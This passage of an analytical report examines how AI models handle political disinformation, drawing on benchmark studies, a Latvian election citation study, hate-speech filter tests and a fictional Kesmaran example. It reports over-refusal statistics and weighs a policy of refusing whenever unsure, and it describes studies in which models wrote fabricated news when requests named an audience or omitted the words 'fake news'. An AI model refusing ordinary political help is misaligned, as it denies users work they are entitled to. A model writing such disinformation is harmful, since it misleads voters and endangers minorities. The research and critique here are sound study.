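GPT-5 scored 68.2, Claude 4 scored 66.0 and Gemini 2.5 scored 65.1, where guessing would score 50. The open-weight models scored between 56.3 and 62.0. A developer who relied on these answers as a final check would have missed many fabrications.

For the six open-weight models, the team could also look for a signal in the activations, as other researchers have done for refusal. They averaged the activations *h* over the *T* tokens of an article and trained a simple classifier on the result:

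*z* = (1/*T*) Σ *h*<sub>t</sub>

*ŷ* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are numbers that the classifier learns from examples, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the article is to be false. The team did this for every layer of the model and combined the results. The scores rose to between 66.0 and 82.6. DeepSeek-70B gained the most, rising from 62.0 to 82.6. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that models distinguish true from false news better internally than in their answers, and that developers could use this to prevent fabrications.

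The classifier's result calls for caution, partly because it learned from labelled examples, whereas the models had to answer without any. More seriously, a model had written all the false articles, while the true ones came from news outlets, so the classifier could have scored well just by telling machine writing from journalism. Having the same model write accurate articles too would remove that difference. Even a genuine internal signal would depend on what the model has learned, because a model that has never encountered the warehouse fire has no true account to compare with the worker's story.

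### False stories written for a particular audience

Disinformation operators often want the same story in several versions, such as one for pensioners and another for students. *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined whether asking for such versions weakens a model's safeguards. The researchers gave eight models 324 false narratives from collections such as that of the American fact-checker PolitiFact, and asked for articles in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Some requests named no audience, while others described one of 150 reader profiles, each combining a country, a generation and a political leaning. The resulting dataset, AI-TRAITS, contains about 1.6 million texts.

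The team counted a request as successful only if the model wrote a fluent article without any warning. Naming an audience raised the overall success rate from 78.2% to 82.2%. The models were all from 2024 or earlier, and they differed widely:

| Model | No audience named (%) | Audience named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 74.7 |
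| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4 | 53.3 |

When the request didn't say who would read the article, English had the lowest success rate, at 75.6%, compared with 80.3% for Hindi and 80.7% for Portuguese. When the request named an audience, the English rate rose to 83.5%, while the Hindi rate was nearly unchanged at 80.4%. Naming an audience therefore eliminated the small advantage of English-language safeguards over Hindi ones.

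Some requests in AI-TRAITS gave the model a false claim without saying that it was false, unlike the requests in *JailNewsBench*. AI-TRAITS therefore partly tests the model's knowledge, though of claims that fact-checkers had already covered in English.

It is less clear how well the models adapted the stories. Leite and colleagues report that, according to automatic labels, Grok-2 and GPT-4o tailored over 80% of their texts to country, generation and political leaning at once. Human annotators often disagreed on what counted as tailored. Their agreement ranged from 0.10 for Hindi to 0.48 for Portuguese, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a sample of successful articles, they eventually labelled 62% of the articles for Brazil as tailored to at least some degree, compared with 19% of the 27 articles for Ukraine.

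A model also needs little regional context to mention a reader's nationality. If asked to write for older Harvest Party voters, it could add a pension and a village square without recognizing that "cleaning the river" would mean something to them.

### A dialect with 100,000 speakers

In a very small language, the operator's first problem may be that the model writes badly. Kucharavy, Seppey and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Languages LLM Disinformation is Within Reach*, studied Walliserdeutsch, a Swiss German dialect with about 100,000 speakers. Most speakers of standard German or other Swiss dialects can't understand it, and it varies considerably within its region. The team tried to produce texts that would pass as a native speaker's. They gave leading models a few examples to imitate, but people could easily tell that a machine had written the results, even when native speakers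 wrote the prompts.

An expert got better results by further training a small model on the dialect, using a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. The imitation was only partly successful, but it required few resources and worked even with a model whose developers claimed no ability in any Germanic language. Poor fluency in commercial chatbots therefore protects a small community more from casual misuse than from a determined expert. Someone who trains and runs a model on their own computer also avoids a commercial service's account monitoring and separate filters.

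### Estonia's test of Russian narratives

The risk is that the model's answer confirms what the grandmother already believes, even though she is not trying to deceive anyone. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, has built a test for this kind of failure. The institute's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* describes the public leaderboard that includes this test. The leaderboard's six tests cover models' language, knowledge, alignment and safety.

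According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the propaganda test has 75 questions in Estonian, Russian and English and covers 14 narratives. Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* lists some of the narratives: that Russia is lawfully evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones, that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastwards, that Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians have no distinct identities, and that the Soviet Union was a peaceful power that selflessly freed Europe from fascism.

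The questions come in neutral, biased and manipulative forms. For Kesmara, a neutral question might be "What caused the granary fire of 1958?" A biased one might be "How much of the blame for the hunger after the fire belongs to the Ruvani?", and a manipulative one might be "Explain why historians keep covering up the Ruvani's guilt." A model that answers the neutral question correctly could still accept the accusation in the other two, because both presuppose it while asking about something else.

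The models had no web search or other tools, so the test measured only what they had learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the answer repeated Russian talking points. The institute had calibrated Claude's scoring, and disinformation experts from Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda, checked it.

The institute tested 60 models for the launch in mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 came first with an overall score of 95.2, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked behind the Claude models, and that the French company Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third.

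Mistral's most advanced model came 47th. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) reported that the institute judged all four of the company's models likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers. Trabucchi writes that all four scored below 40%, but does not explain how that figure relates to the five-point scale. Trabucchi adds that the study does not show that Mistral spreads disinformation deliberately.

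Mistral replied that the institute had tested "raw" models, before customers had optimised and validated them, and that its own product, Vibe Work, filters out questionable sources. A test of a raw model doesn't measure a finished product, but many people use Mistral's models without Vibe Work, and a source filter would do little about a narrative the model learned in training. Trabucchi points out that government and security bodies often choose open models because they can't send confidential data to a commercial cloud service. Those bodies would have to build the missing safeguards themselves.

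Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, told the Financial Times that commercial models seemed more robust than open-source ones, though he had expected better from Mistral. Openness can't be the whole explanation, because Nemotron 3, which anyone can download, ranked near the top.

### A Claude model as judge

A Claude model judged a ranking that Claude models led. This needn't involve any deliberate favouritism. Models from the same company tend to learn similar ideas of what a good answer looks like, so Claude Opus 4.5 may give extra credit for the kind of rebuttal that it would have written itself. Propastop's check offers some reassurance, but a judge can agree with experts on most answers and still favour one company slightly. To measure this, the experts could score a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The bias toward Claude would then be

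bias = (*J*<sub>Claude</sub> − *H*<sub>Claude</sub>) − (*J*<sub>other</sub> − *H*<sub>other</sub>)

where *J* is the judge model's average score and *H* is the experts' average score for the same answers. A judge that is equally generous to everyone would have a bias of zero.

The objection weakens the evidence for Claude's lead much more than the evidence against Mistral, because favouring Claude would not by itself push Mistral below Chinese models. The Decoder also cites a separate study in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found a misinformation rate of 36.67% for Mistral. *XL-SafetyBench*, which used GPT-5.2 as the judge, provides some outside support for Claude. In its tests, two Claude models resisted harmful requests better than the other eight leading models. But this measured refusal, and a model that refuses well may still accept a false assumption in a question.

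Comparing models across tests suggests that a model can be poor at refusing to write false narratives but better at not repeating them in answers. Claude 4 wrote fabricated news for nearly half of the plain requests in *JailNewsBench*, yet its successors topped the Estonian ranking. Grok-2 wrote almost every false article that Leite and colleagues requested, while some Grok models did better than Mistral's on the Estonian questions. These comparisons involve different versions of the models, so they are only suggestive. No test has yet asked the same models both to write each narrative and to answer a question that assumes it is true.

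The Estonian narratives are also as well known as the falsehoods about American elections that chatbots reliably refuted, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would challenge a month-old rumour about a warehouse. The score also depends on a state-funded institute's judgement of which answers are correct. That judgement is easier to defend on the deportation of children than on what NATO promised in 1990.

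### The same question in Latvian and Russian

When a chatbot can search the web, the language of a question also affects which sources it finds. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises a study of Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. For the study, Jan Fillies, Gundars Bergmanis-Korāts and Päivi Tampere of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga put 54 questions to Claude, Gemini, an OpenAI search service and Google AI in Latvian, Russian and English. They did this over ten weeks around the election and analysed 18,263 answers.

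| Share of answers citing at least one such source | Latvian (%) | English (%) | Russian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned or influenced by a hostile state | 4.0 | 9.8 | 34.6 |
| Owned by a hostile state | 1.4 | 6.6 | 17.8 |

The Russian answers cited hostile sources more often than the Latvian ones for 52 of the 54 questions. History, language policy and minority rights were the worst subjects. When the question was whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, up to 80% of the answers cited at least one hostile source.

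An answer can cite a hostile source without repeating a false narrative. Answers to factual questions were mostly accurate. Claude, for example, used Russia's Central Election Commission to describe Latvia's voting system correctly. But a reader could easily mistake the source as neutral. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google AI in 20% and OpenAI's service in 16.8%. The chatbots all had access to much the same web, so the companies' choices about search must matter. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, possibly because Anthropic had changed its search or filters.

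Gemini did best in an earlier, much smaller test. In September 2025, *Experiment* (2025), by the Latvian investigative journalism group Re:Baltica, put four loaded questions in Latvian and Russian to the free versions of five chatbots. Four of the five cited Russian-funded outlets or sites that spread Kremlin narratives, Grok most often and Gemini least. Four questions are too few for a reliable ranking, and the two studies used different questions and counted sources differently. Still, the reversal is a reason not to rely on an old score for a product whose search system may have changed.

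In a similar study of 13,476 answers about Sweden's election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of the Russian answers, 0.1% of the Swedish ones, and under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. Speaking a minority language was therefore not the problem in itself. Russia has spent decades producing material for Russian speakers abroad, and the chatbots retrieved it. Most of the material they retrieved was not covert. The Pravda network, which publishes huge numbers of articles, apparently to influence AI systems, accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile sources. The source the chatbots cited most was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives.

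Somali speakers in Sweden were safer in this respect, perhaps only because nobody had produced comparable material in Somali. The same could be true of Kesmaran until the Harvest Party launches its own news site.

### Four versions of one model

Governments and volunteers sometimes respond to such problems by adapting an open model to their own language. They may expect a model made for their country to resist hostile narratives about it. Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested this expectation in *Friend or Foe?*, using the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and three models that other developers built from it. Two of these, Lapa and MamayLM, are adapted for Ukrainian users, and the third, Saiga, is adapted for Russian users.

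The researchers chose ten disputed narratives about Ukraine, including the claims that Ukrainians and Russians are one people, that the United States organised the 2014 revolution in Kyiv, and that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each narrative, a model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised account and the Russian one. Under an analytical prompt, the model first had to rank the arguments as a neutral historian would, while under a conversational prompt it only had to summarise each side briefly. Testing four models on all ten narratives, in three languages and with both prompts, produced 240 results.

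With the analytical prompt in Russian, the average share for the recognised account was 78% for Saiga, 77.5% for MamayLM, 70% for the original Gemma and 50.5% for Lapa. Lapa gave the Russian account the larger share on six of the ten narratives. On the claim about a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the recognised account 30%, while Saiga gave it 95%.

Lapa also did worst in the other languages. To compare them, Kamińska and Klynina calculated how far each model's score *s* was from the average of all four:

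deviation = *s*<sub>model</sub> − *s̄*

With the analytical prompt, Lapa's average deviation per narrative was −9.5 points in English, −12 in Ukrainian and −18.5 in Russian. Saiga's was +5.5, +7 and +9, respectively. Lapa's low scores pull down the average, which makes the other models look better by this measure.

The results show that a model's intended audience was a poor guide to how it would answer. Kamińska and Klynina call it a paradox that Lapa, a Ukrainian-oriented model, resisted Russian narratives least and Saiga, a Russian-oriented one, resisted them most. But MamayLM is also Ukrainian-oriented, and with the analytical prompt in Russian it scored almost the same as Saiga and 27 points higher than Lapa, so the results don't show that adapting a model to Ukrainian weakens its resistance.

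Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain Lapa's answer about the Nazi regime, since both Lapa and Saiga mentioned Ukraine's democratic institutions and the poor election results of its far-right parties. Saiga labeled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate historical counterarguments of equal standing. The researchers suspect that Lapa's additional training was largely literature and everyday language, whereas Saiga's included more political journalism and direct rebuttals of these claims, though they examined neither set of texts. Lapa may also have had too little additional training in Russian and fallen back on what Gemma had learned from Russian sources.

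The percentages are an imperfect measure of what a model would tell someone. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote in its analytical answer that the evidence for this was significantly stronger, but gave it only 35%. It gave the same position 75% with the conversational prompt. MamayLM's advantage over the average in Russian also disappeared with the conversational prompt. The study covers one conflict and one base model. Each result also depends on a single wording, because repeating a prompt five times with randomness switched off could only produce the same answer.

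The models agreed most on the best-documented events. With the analytical prompt in Russian, all four gave exactly 75% to the recognised account of Russia's annexation of Crimea, and Lapa never went below 60% on the killings in Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the extensive legal and forensic documentation of both events. Kesmara's documentation is an inquiry into a faulty stove, probably held in one archive and written in one language. A local developer could train a model on every Kesmaran novel and recipe without including that inquiry, and the model would write well about the river but still give the grandmother the Harvest Party's account of 1958.

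## Telling manipulation from legitimate political speech

"They took our land, and the government protects them" could be written by a Ruvani farmer whose family lost its orchard in 1958 or by a Harvest Party candidate who wants the Ruvani off the east bank. If a model refused angry political language, it would turn away the farmer as well as the candidate, but accepting all of it would help the candidate campaign for a second expulsion.

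### Four criteria

Four features of a text are better grounds for suspicion than anger:

- The author presents an invention as fact, such as the arrest near the burned warehouse.
- The author pretends to be someone else, as when one party office posts as twelve unconnected pensioners.
- The text urges readers to harm a group, drive it out or take away its rights.
- The text keeps people from voting, through a wrong date, an invented document requirement or a threat.

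Each of these criteria needs limits. People are often sincerely wrong about politics, and a model should correct their mistakes rather than refuse to help. Writing anonymously is different from using a false identity, since a Ruvani writer may leave her name off a letter so that no one breaks her windows. The voting criterion is the easiest to apply, because a model can check a polling date against the one the election office publishes.

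### Four hard cases

Suppose that in 1931 Ruvani militiamen shot forty farmers at a ford. Each day of the campaign, the Harvest Party accurately posts one victim's name and age under its own name, and ends the post with "Their grandsons have come home." A Ruvani woman writes to a newspaper that "Kesmarans are thieves who sleep in our beds." A satirist publishes a mock Harvest Party notice telling the Ruvani to vote on the other side of the border. A reporter asks a chatbot to edit an article that quotes "A clean river by spring" and explains what the bands meant by it in 1958.

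| Text | Invention | False identity | Urges action against a group | Keeps people from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massacre posts | No | No | By implication | Perhaps, through fear |
| Woman's letter | Exaggerates | No | No, but insults one | No |
| Mock notice | As a joke | As a joke | In the party's voice | If someone believes it |
| Reporter's article | No | No | Only in a quotation | No |

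The massacre posts are the most dangerous of the four texts but don't plainly meet any of the criteria, while the satirist's notice appears to meet them all.

The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action, a framework for deciding when speech becomes incitement, works better for these cases because it covers more than the text. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) lists its six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's position and influence, the speaker's intent, the content and form, how widely the text spreads, and how likely it is to contribute to harm. Most of these factors count against the Harvest Party's posts. The posts come from a party that may soon govern, reach the whole province, and blame living people for their grandfathers' crime in a place that has already expelled them once.

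The woman's insult is cruder, but she has no means of driving anyone out. Belonging to a minority is not in itself an excuse under the Rabat factors, though, and a Ruvani commander who used her words in front of armed men would be inciting them. The satirist's intent stops being clear if someone shares a screenshot without the satirist's name. A model could help with the joke and suggest an impossible polling date, such as 31 June, so that nobody misses the vote. Refusing the reporter would protect no one, since the posters are already up and the article explains them.

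A chatbot can reliably see only one of the six factors, the content and form. It can judge the political context if it knows enough, but it mostly depends on the user for the rest. A historian or a memorial committee might want the same forty names. The chatbot could write the list for any of them and decline to add the line about the grandsons, because that line turns a record of the dead into an accusation against their killers' descendants.

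A model that looked only for open calls to violence would miss most of this material. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar identified 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. Three quarters contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, 61% blamed a whole group for crimes, and 22% used fabricated events, quotations or context. Only 1% incited imminent physical harm. The 1% is an undercount because the organisation reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the data, but it says including them would not have changed the order of the categories.

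If collective blame were added to the criteria, the model would flag the line about the grandsons. It would also flag the remark by the woman who called Kesmarans thieves, unless it considered who was speaking and what her words could lead to.

### Facebook and one Burmese word

Facebook had this problem in Myanmar with the word *kalar*. People use it for foreigners, mostly those of Indian origin, and Buddhist nationalists have made it a slur against Muslims. It also appears in the ordinary Burmese words for chickpeas and chairs. In May 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained it. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) shows a removed post in which a user, testing whether Facebook would delete it, wrote about wanting to sit on a chair, eat split-pea curry and watch an Indian film. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook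 ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, another user, Aung Kaung Myat, could not post for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts with the word in them.

The written rule was more careful than that. Writing for Facebook in *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017) said the company meant to remove *kalar* only when someone used it to attack a person or group. Allan admitted that Facebook had struggled to enforce the rule, mainly because of "the challenges of understanding the context", and expected the difficulty to last. Facebook had made a similar mistake in English the year before, when it took down a post by the American activist Shaun King, who had received hate mail and shared it to condemn it.

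The removals also alienated people Facebook needed. WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reports that angry users blamed members of the local technology community, who had been helping the company find dangerous content. Facebook missed much of that content in the same year that it deleted posts about chairs. Human Rights Myanmar cites a United Nations investigation of 10,000 posts from July to December 2017, which found that coordinated campaigns had dehumanised the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the military's atrocities against them.

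Facebook's moderators continued to make errors with Burmese. After the 2021 military coup in Myanmar, they translated a phrase in one post as an insult to Chinese people and removed the post as hate speech. Digital Watch's *Facebook Oversight Board orders the platform to restore post* reports that the board, which reviews Facebook's decisions, found the translation inaccurate and read the post as criticism of the Chinese government. The user's appeal had asked for a reviewer who understood Burmese.

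Recent monitoring by Human Rights Myanmar shows that reporting a harmful post in Burmese rarely gets it taken down. Of the 232 posts in the study, 100 were still online after a month. The organisation reported all 100, and Facebook removed three. It removed another 13 after appeals, leaving 84, or 36% of the original total. These figures don't measure Facebook's overall accuracy, because researchers found the posts through searches and referrals and can't tell how many of the early deletions users had made themselves.

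### Missing hate and stopping harmless speech

Lowering a filter's sensitivity normally lets more harm through, and raising it blocks more harmless speech. A filter that handles a language badly can make both errors often. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) argues that the two errors share a cause: filters classify a message by its wording instead of by what it does. In the paper's example, a child receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from an unknown adult, and then from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The wording is identical, so only the sender and the surrounding conversation reveal the danger. Similarly, what the Kesmaran slogan does depends on whether it appears on a party poster or on the schoolteacher's banner.

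The team tested five systems in eleven languages: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of the safety model Qwen3Guard, and another safety model, PolyGuard. Native-speaking experts had written or checked the test texts. The harmless texts resembled hate, for instance by quoting it to condemn it. The hateful texts contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless texts that a system marked as hateful, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

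| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 4.3 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3 / 15.0 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

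PolyGuard marked more harmless texts as hateful in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of the implicit hate in Arabic, compared with at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers therefore had more harmless texts removed and were less protected from hate.

The word list produced no false positives in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the text being tested, so it matched nothing. An auditor who counted only wrongful removals would have rated it the fairest system in the test. This is comprehension-masked safety in reverse, where a failure to process the language looks like tolerance.

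A larger model improved hate speech detection much more in some languages than in others. To compare systems without choosing a cutoff score, Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often each one scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Between the small and the larger Qwen3Guard, the average across nine of the languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers did much better on the same texts, scoring 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure.

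The test covered hate speech rather than politics, and none of its languages is especially poor in resources. Other developers built the three safety models to judge requests to chatbots, not posts. Sabadin and both colleagues have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them a commercial interest in the argument. Their results show that current filters rely too much on wording, but they didn't test whether a filter built around behaviour would do better.

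### The argument for refusing when unsure

A developer who worries about a second expulsion might reason as follows:

1. A model that lacks regional context can't rule out that a political request serves a harmful narrative.
2. Such a narrative can lead to violence, which nobody can undo and which falls on people who never used the model.
3. A refusal costs the user only some time and effort.
4. It is right to accept a small cost in order to avoid a risk of severe harm to others.
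5. The model can tell when it lacks the context.

The developer concludes that the model should refuse whenever it is unsure. Myanmar shows that the second premise is strong, but the third looks much weaker because models are unsure most often in the languages they know least. Under this policy, the model would refuse Kesmaran speakers, including Ruvani families trying to write about what happened to them, far more often than English speakers. The policy would most harm people who depend on a chatbot because their language has few other tools.

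The policy also favours incumbents. The governing Civic Union has a press office that can write leaflets without a chatbot, while three people starting a new party on the east bank may have no such office. Models are likely to know the official account of events best. A ministry's statement that the Ruvani "left" could pass as neutral history, whereas a petition saying that armed neighbours expelled them would look contentious and probably be refused.

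A refusal without an explanation also leaves the user uninformed. The schoolteacher doesn't learn that the slogan she wants on her banner frightens some of her pupils' parents, and she may paint it anyway. Even with an explanation, a user may learn only that the topic is "sensitive".

The fifth premise fails in the case that matters most. The chatbot that laid out the printer's leaflet registered no uncertainty because it recognized only a slogan about a river. A rule for uncertain cases would not have stopped it, but might well have stopped a student who asked openly about the expulsion.

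### Stopping 575 requests to catch 80

False refusals can outnumber correct ones even when a model is fairly accurate. Suppose that 1% of political requests are manipulative, and that a model stops 80% of those but also wrongly stops 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are manipulative and the model stops 80 of them. It also stops 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only 80 of the 575 requests it stops are manipulative, or about 14%. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are manipulative, *c* the share of those that the model catches, and *w* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly stops, then

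share of stopped requests that are manipulative = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | *b* | *c* | *w* | Manipulative share of stopped requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Fewer wrongful stops | 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| Coordinated campaign before an election | 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Model with weak Kesmaran | 1% | 40% | 20% | 2% |

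These figures are illustrative, and the true share of manipulative requests could be well above or below 1%. A low percentage doesn't by itself make refusal wrong, because helping with a threat is worse than delaying a leaflet. In the original example, the model wrongly refuses about six legitimate requests for each manipulative one it catches, so refusal is worthwhile if each correct refusal prevents more than about six times the harm that a false refusal causes. For the model with weak Kesmaran, the ratio is about 50 to one.

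The benefit of a refusal is the harm it prevents, which may be small if the party worker can write the posts himself in an afternoon. The model can also reduce the burden of wrongly stopping people by asking a question instead of refusing, so that 495 people lose half a minute each.

### The argument for answering unless harm is evident

The opposite policy has a case of its own:

1. Nearly all political requests are legitimate.
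2. Help with political writing is valuable, above all to people who have no press office.
3. A model that can't recognise a harmful narrative can't choose the right requests to refuse.
4. Platforms, journalists, opponents and courts can deal with the harm that gets through.

On this view, the model should answer unless the harm is evident. The first premise may be true of requests but misleading about output, because one person with a program can produce more political text than thousands of ordinary users. The man in Gaibandha generated at least 1,500 false headlines.

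The fourth premise is weakest in the places where models have the least knowledge, because the safeguards this policy relies on depend on the same scarce knowledge of language and place. Burmese speakers can't count on Facebook to remove what a chatbot helped to write, and a Kesmaran court would probably rule after the election.

The model may miss a threat that is obvious to a Ruvani family. A policy that requires harm to be evident to the model would therefore protect groups whose persecution English sources describe in detail and offer the Ruvani much less. It would also benefit people who disguise their requests. Models wrote fabricated news several times as often when the request left out the words "fake news", and any party worker can learn to leave them out.

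The third premise is the hardest to answer, because refusing at random helps nobody, but it still leaves room for caution short of refusal. Asked for twenty posts about the river, a chatbot could write one or two that give the date, the meeting place and what to bring. It could also tell the user that it doesn't know whether the slogan has a political history in Kesmara, and ask who will publish the rest. The schoolteacher would get most of what she needs, while the Harvest Party would get only practical details about the event. The chatbot can refuse only requests that clearly meet one of the four criteria, such as a request to publicise a false polling date. The model still has to suspect that a local slogan might have a history, but it can consider that possibility for any slogan in an election without knowing about 1958.

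### Refusing a request or avoiding a topic

A model may refuse a political request because of what the user wants done or only because of the subject. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two reasons using PSP, a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld, under its own rules or at a government's request. The other half began as prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China, which a model adapted to other countries.

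The team first gave seven models the explicit prompts. GPT-4o then extracted the topic of each prompt, and the models received only a question of the form "Can you answer questions about" that topic. Yadav and colleagues counted any complete refusal of this masked version as political censorship. They also calculated what share of the refusals disappeared:

*S* = 1 − *R*<sub>masked</sub> / *R*<sub>explicit</sub>

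where *R* is the refusal rate among replies that made sense.

| Model | Refused explicit prompt (%) | Refused masked prompt (%) | *S* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 26.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B distilled version) | 25.8 | 11.8 | 54.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 2.2 | 89.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 7.0 | 65.6 |

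Most of the refusals disappeared when only the topic remained, so they depended on how explicit the request was. Yadav and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B actively censor. The evidence that Llama does so is weak, because 87% of its replies to the masked prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the 26.7% comes from the remaining 13%.

Calling every remaining refusal censorship also assumes what the test is meant to find out. An extracted topic could repeat an accusation from the original prompt, and a model might then have an ordinary safety reason to decline. A model can also easily pass the masked question by saying it can answer questions about a massacre, then evade every one of them.

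The comparison still helps a developer tell whether a model is refusing a specific request or the whole topic. A model that refuses to blame the Ruvani for the granary fire but answers questions about the fire is refusing only the request. If it refuses both, a Ruvani student can't use it to learn her own family's history.

### Who decides

Everyone who could decide what counts as incitement in Kesmara has an interest in the answer. A government knows the place and has legal authority, but it is also a party to the dispute. Myanmar's military committed the atrocities of 2017 and seized power four years later, so a chatbot that followed its definition of harmful speech would have protected the perpetrators. Even a democratic government may prefer its own version of events, and this concern applies, though less strongly, to Estonia's state-funded test of Russian narratives.

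Local annotators are harder for one party to control, but they have loyalties too. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which annotators who held more racist views tended to overlook abuse of Black people and to rate African American dialect as toxic. Party loyalty could plausibly bias annotators in a similar way, with Harvest Party voters seeing a clean-up where Ruvani annotators see a threat. Native speakers can also disagree with the people who write a test. In the French part of the hate-speech test, annotators labelled as hateful 55% of the texts that the test writers considered harmless.

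Majority voting makes this worse for a small minority. If 5% of Kesmarans are Ruvani and a developer picks three annotators at random, the chance that at least one is Ruvani is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The chance that Ruvani annotators form a majority is under 1%. A developer can recruit annotators from each community and record their disagreements instead of averaging them, although someone must still choose which communities to include.

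A decision left to a model's own judgement wouldn't be neutral. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested 13 models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. The test places respondents on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. The models mostly leaned liberal and left, but their framing was more authoritarian in the regional languages.

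The finding is rough. The Political Compass is a Western instrument, even though native speakers checked the translations, and the paper describes the models' answers in Sindhi as consistently libertarian-left in one passage and as moving toward the authoritarian right in another. Nadeem and colleagues measured the models' opinions, not their judgements about manipulation, but if those opinions affect such judgements, a model could treat the same leaflet more leniently in one language than in another.

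### What the laboratories have written

In practice the companies that train the models decide first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using the company's models for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, for undermining people's autonomy, or for weakening their participation in civic life. This covers the false polling date and probably the twenty posts, if the model recognises them as an attempt at exclusion. An earlier version was more specific about politics. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

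OpenAI replaced the 2025 document on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what they require. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, which supports telling the schoolteacher that the slogan may have a history it doesn't know. Care means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social norms.

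A new subsection tells models to "consider context carefully", but the context it describes is evidence about the user's intentions, such as earlier conversations and memories. That evidence could help distinguish the schoolteacher from the party worker. It would not include what happened on the east bank, and without that knowledge the model can't predict the consequences for Ruvani families or follow Kesmaran norms.

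*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so a reversal on political manipulation is unlikely. Its main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

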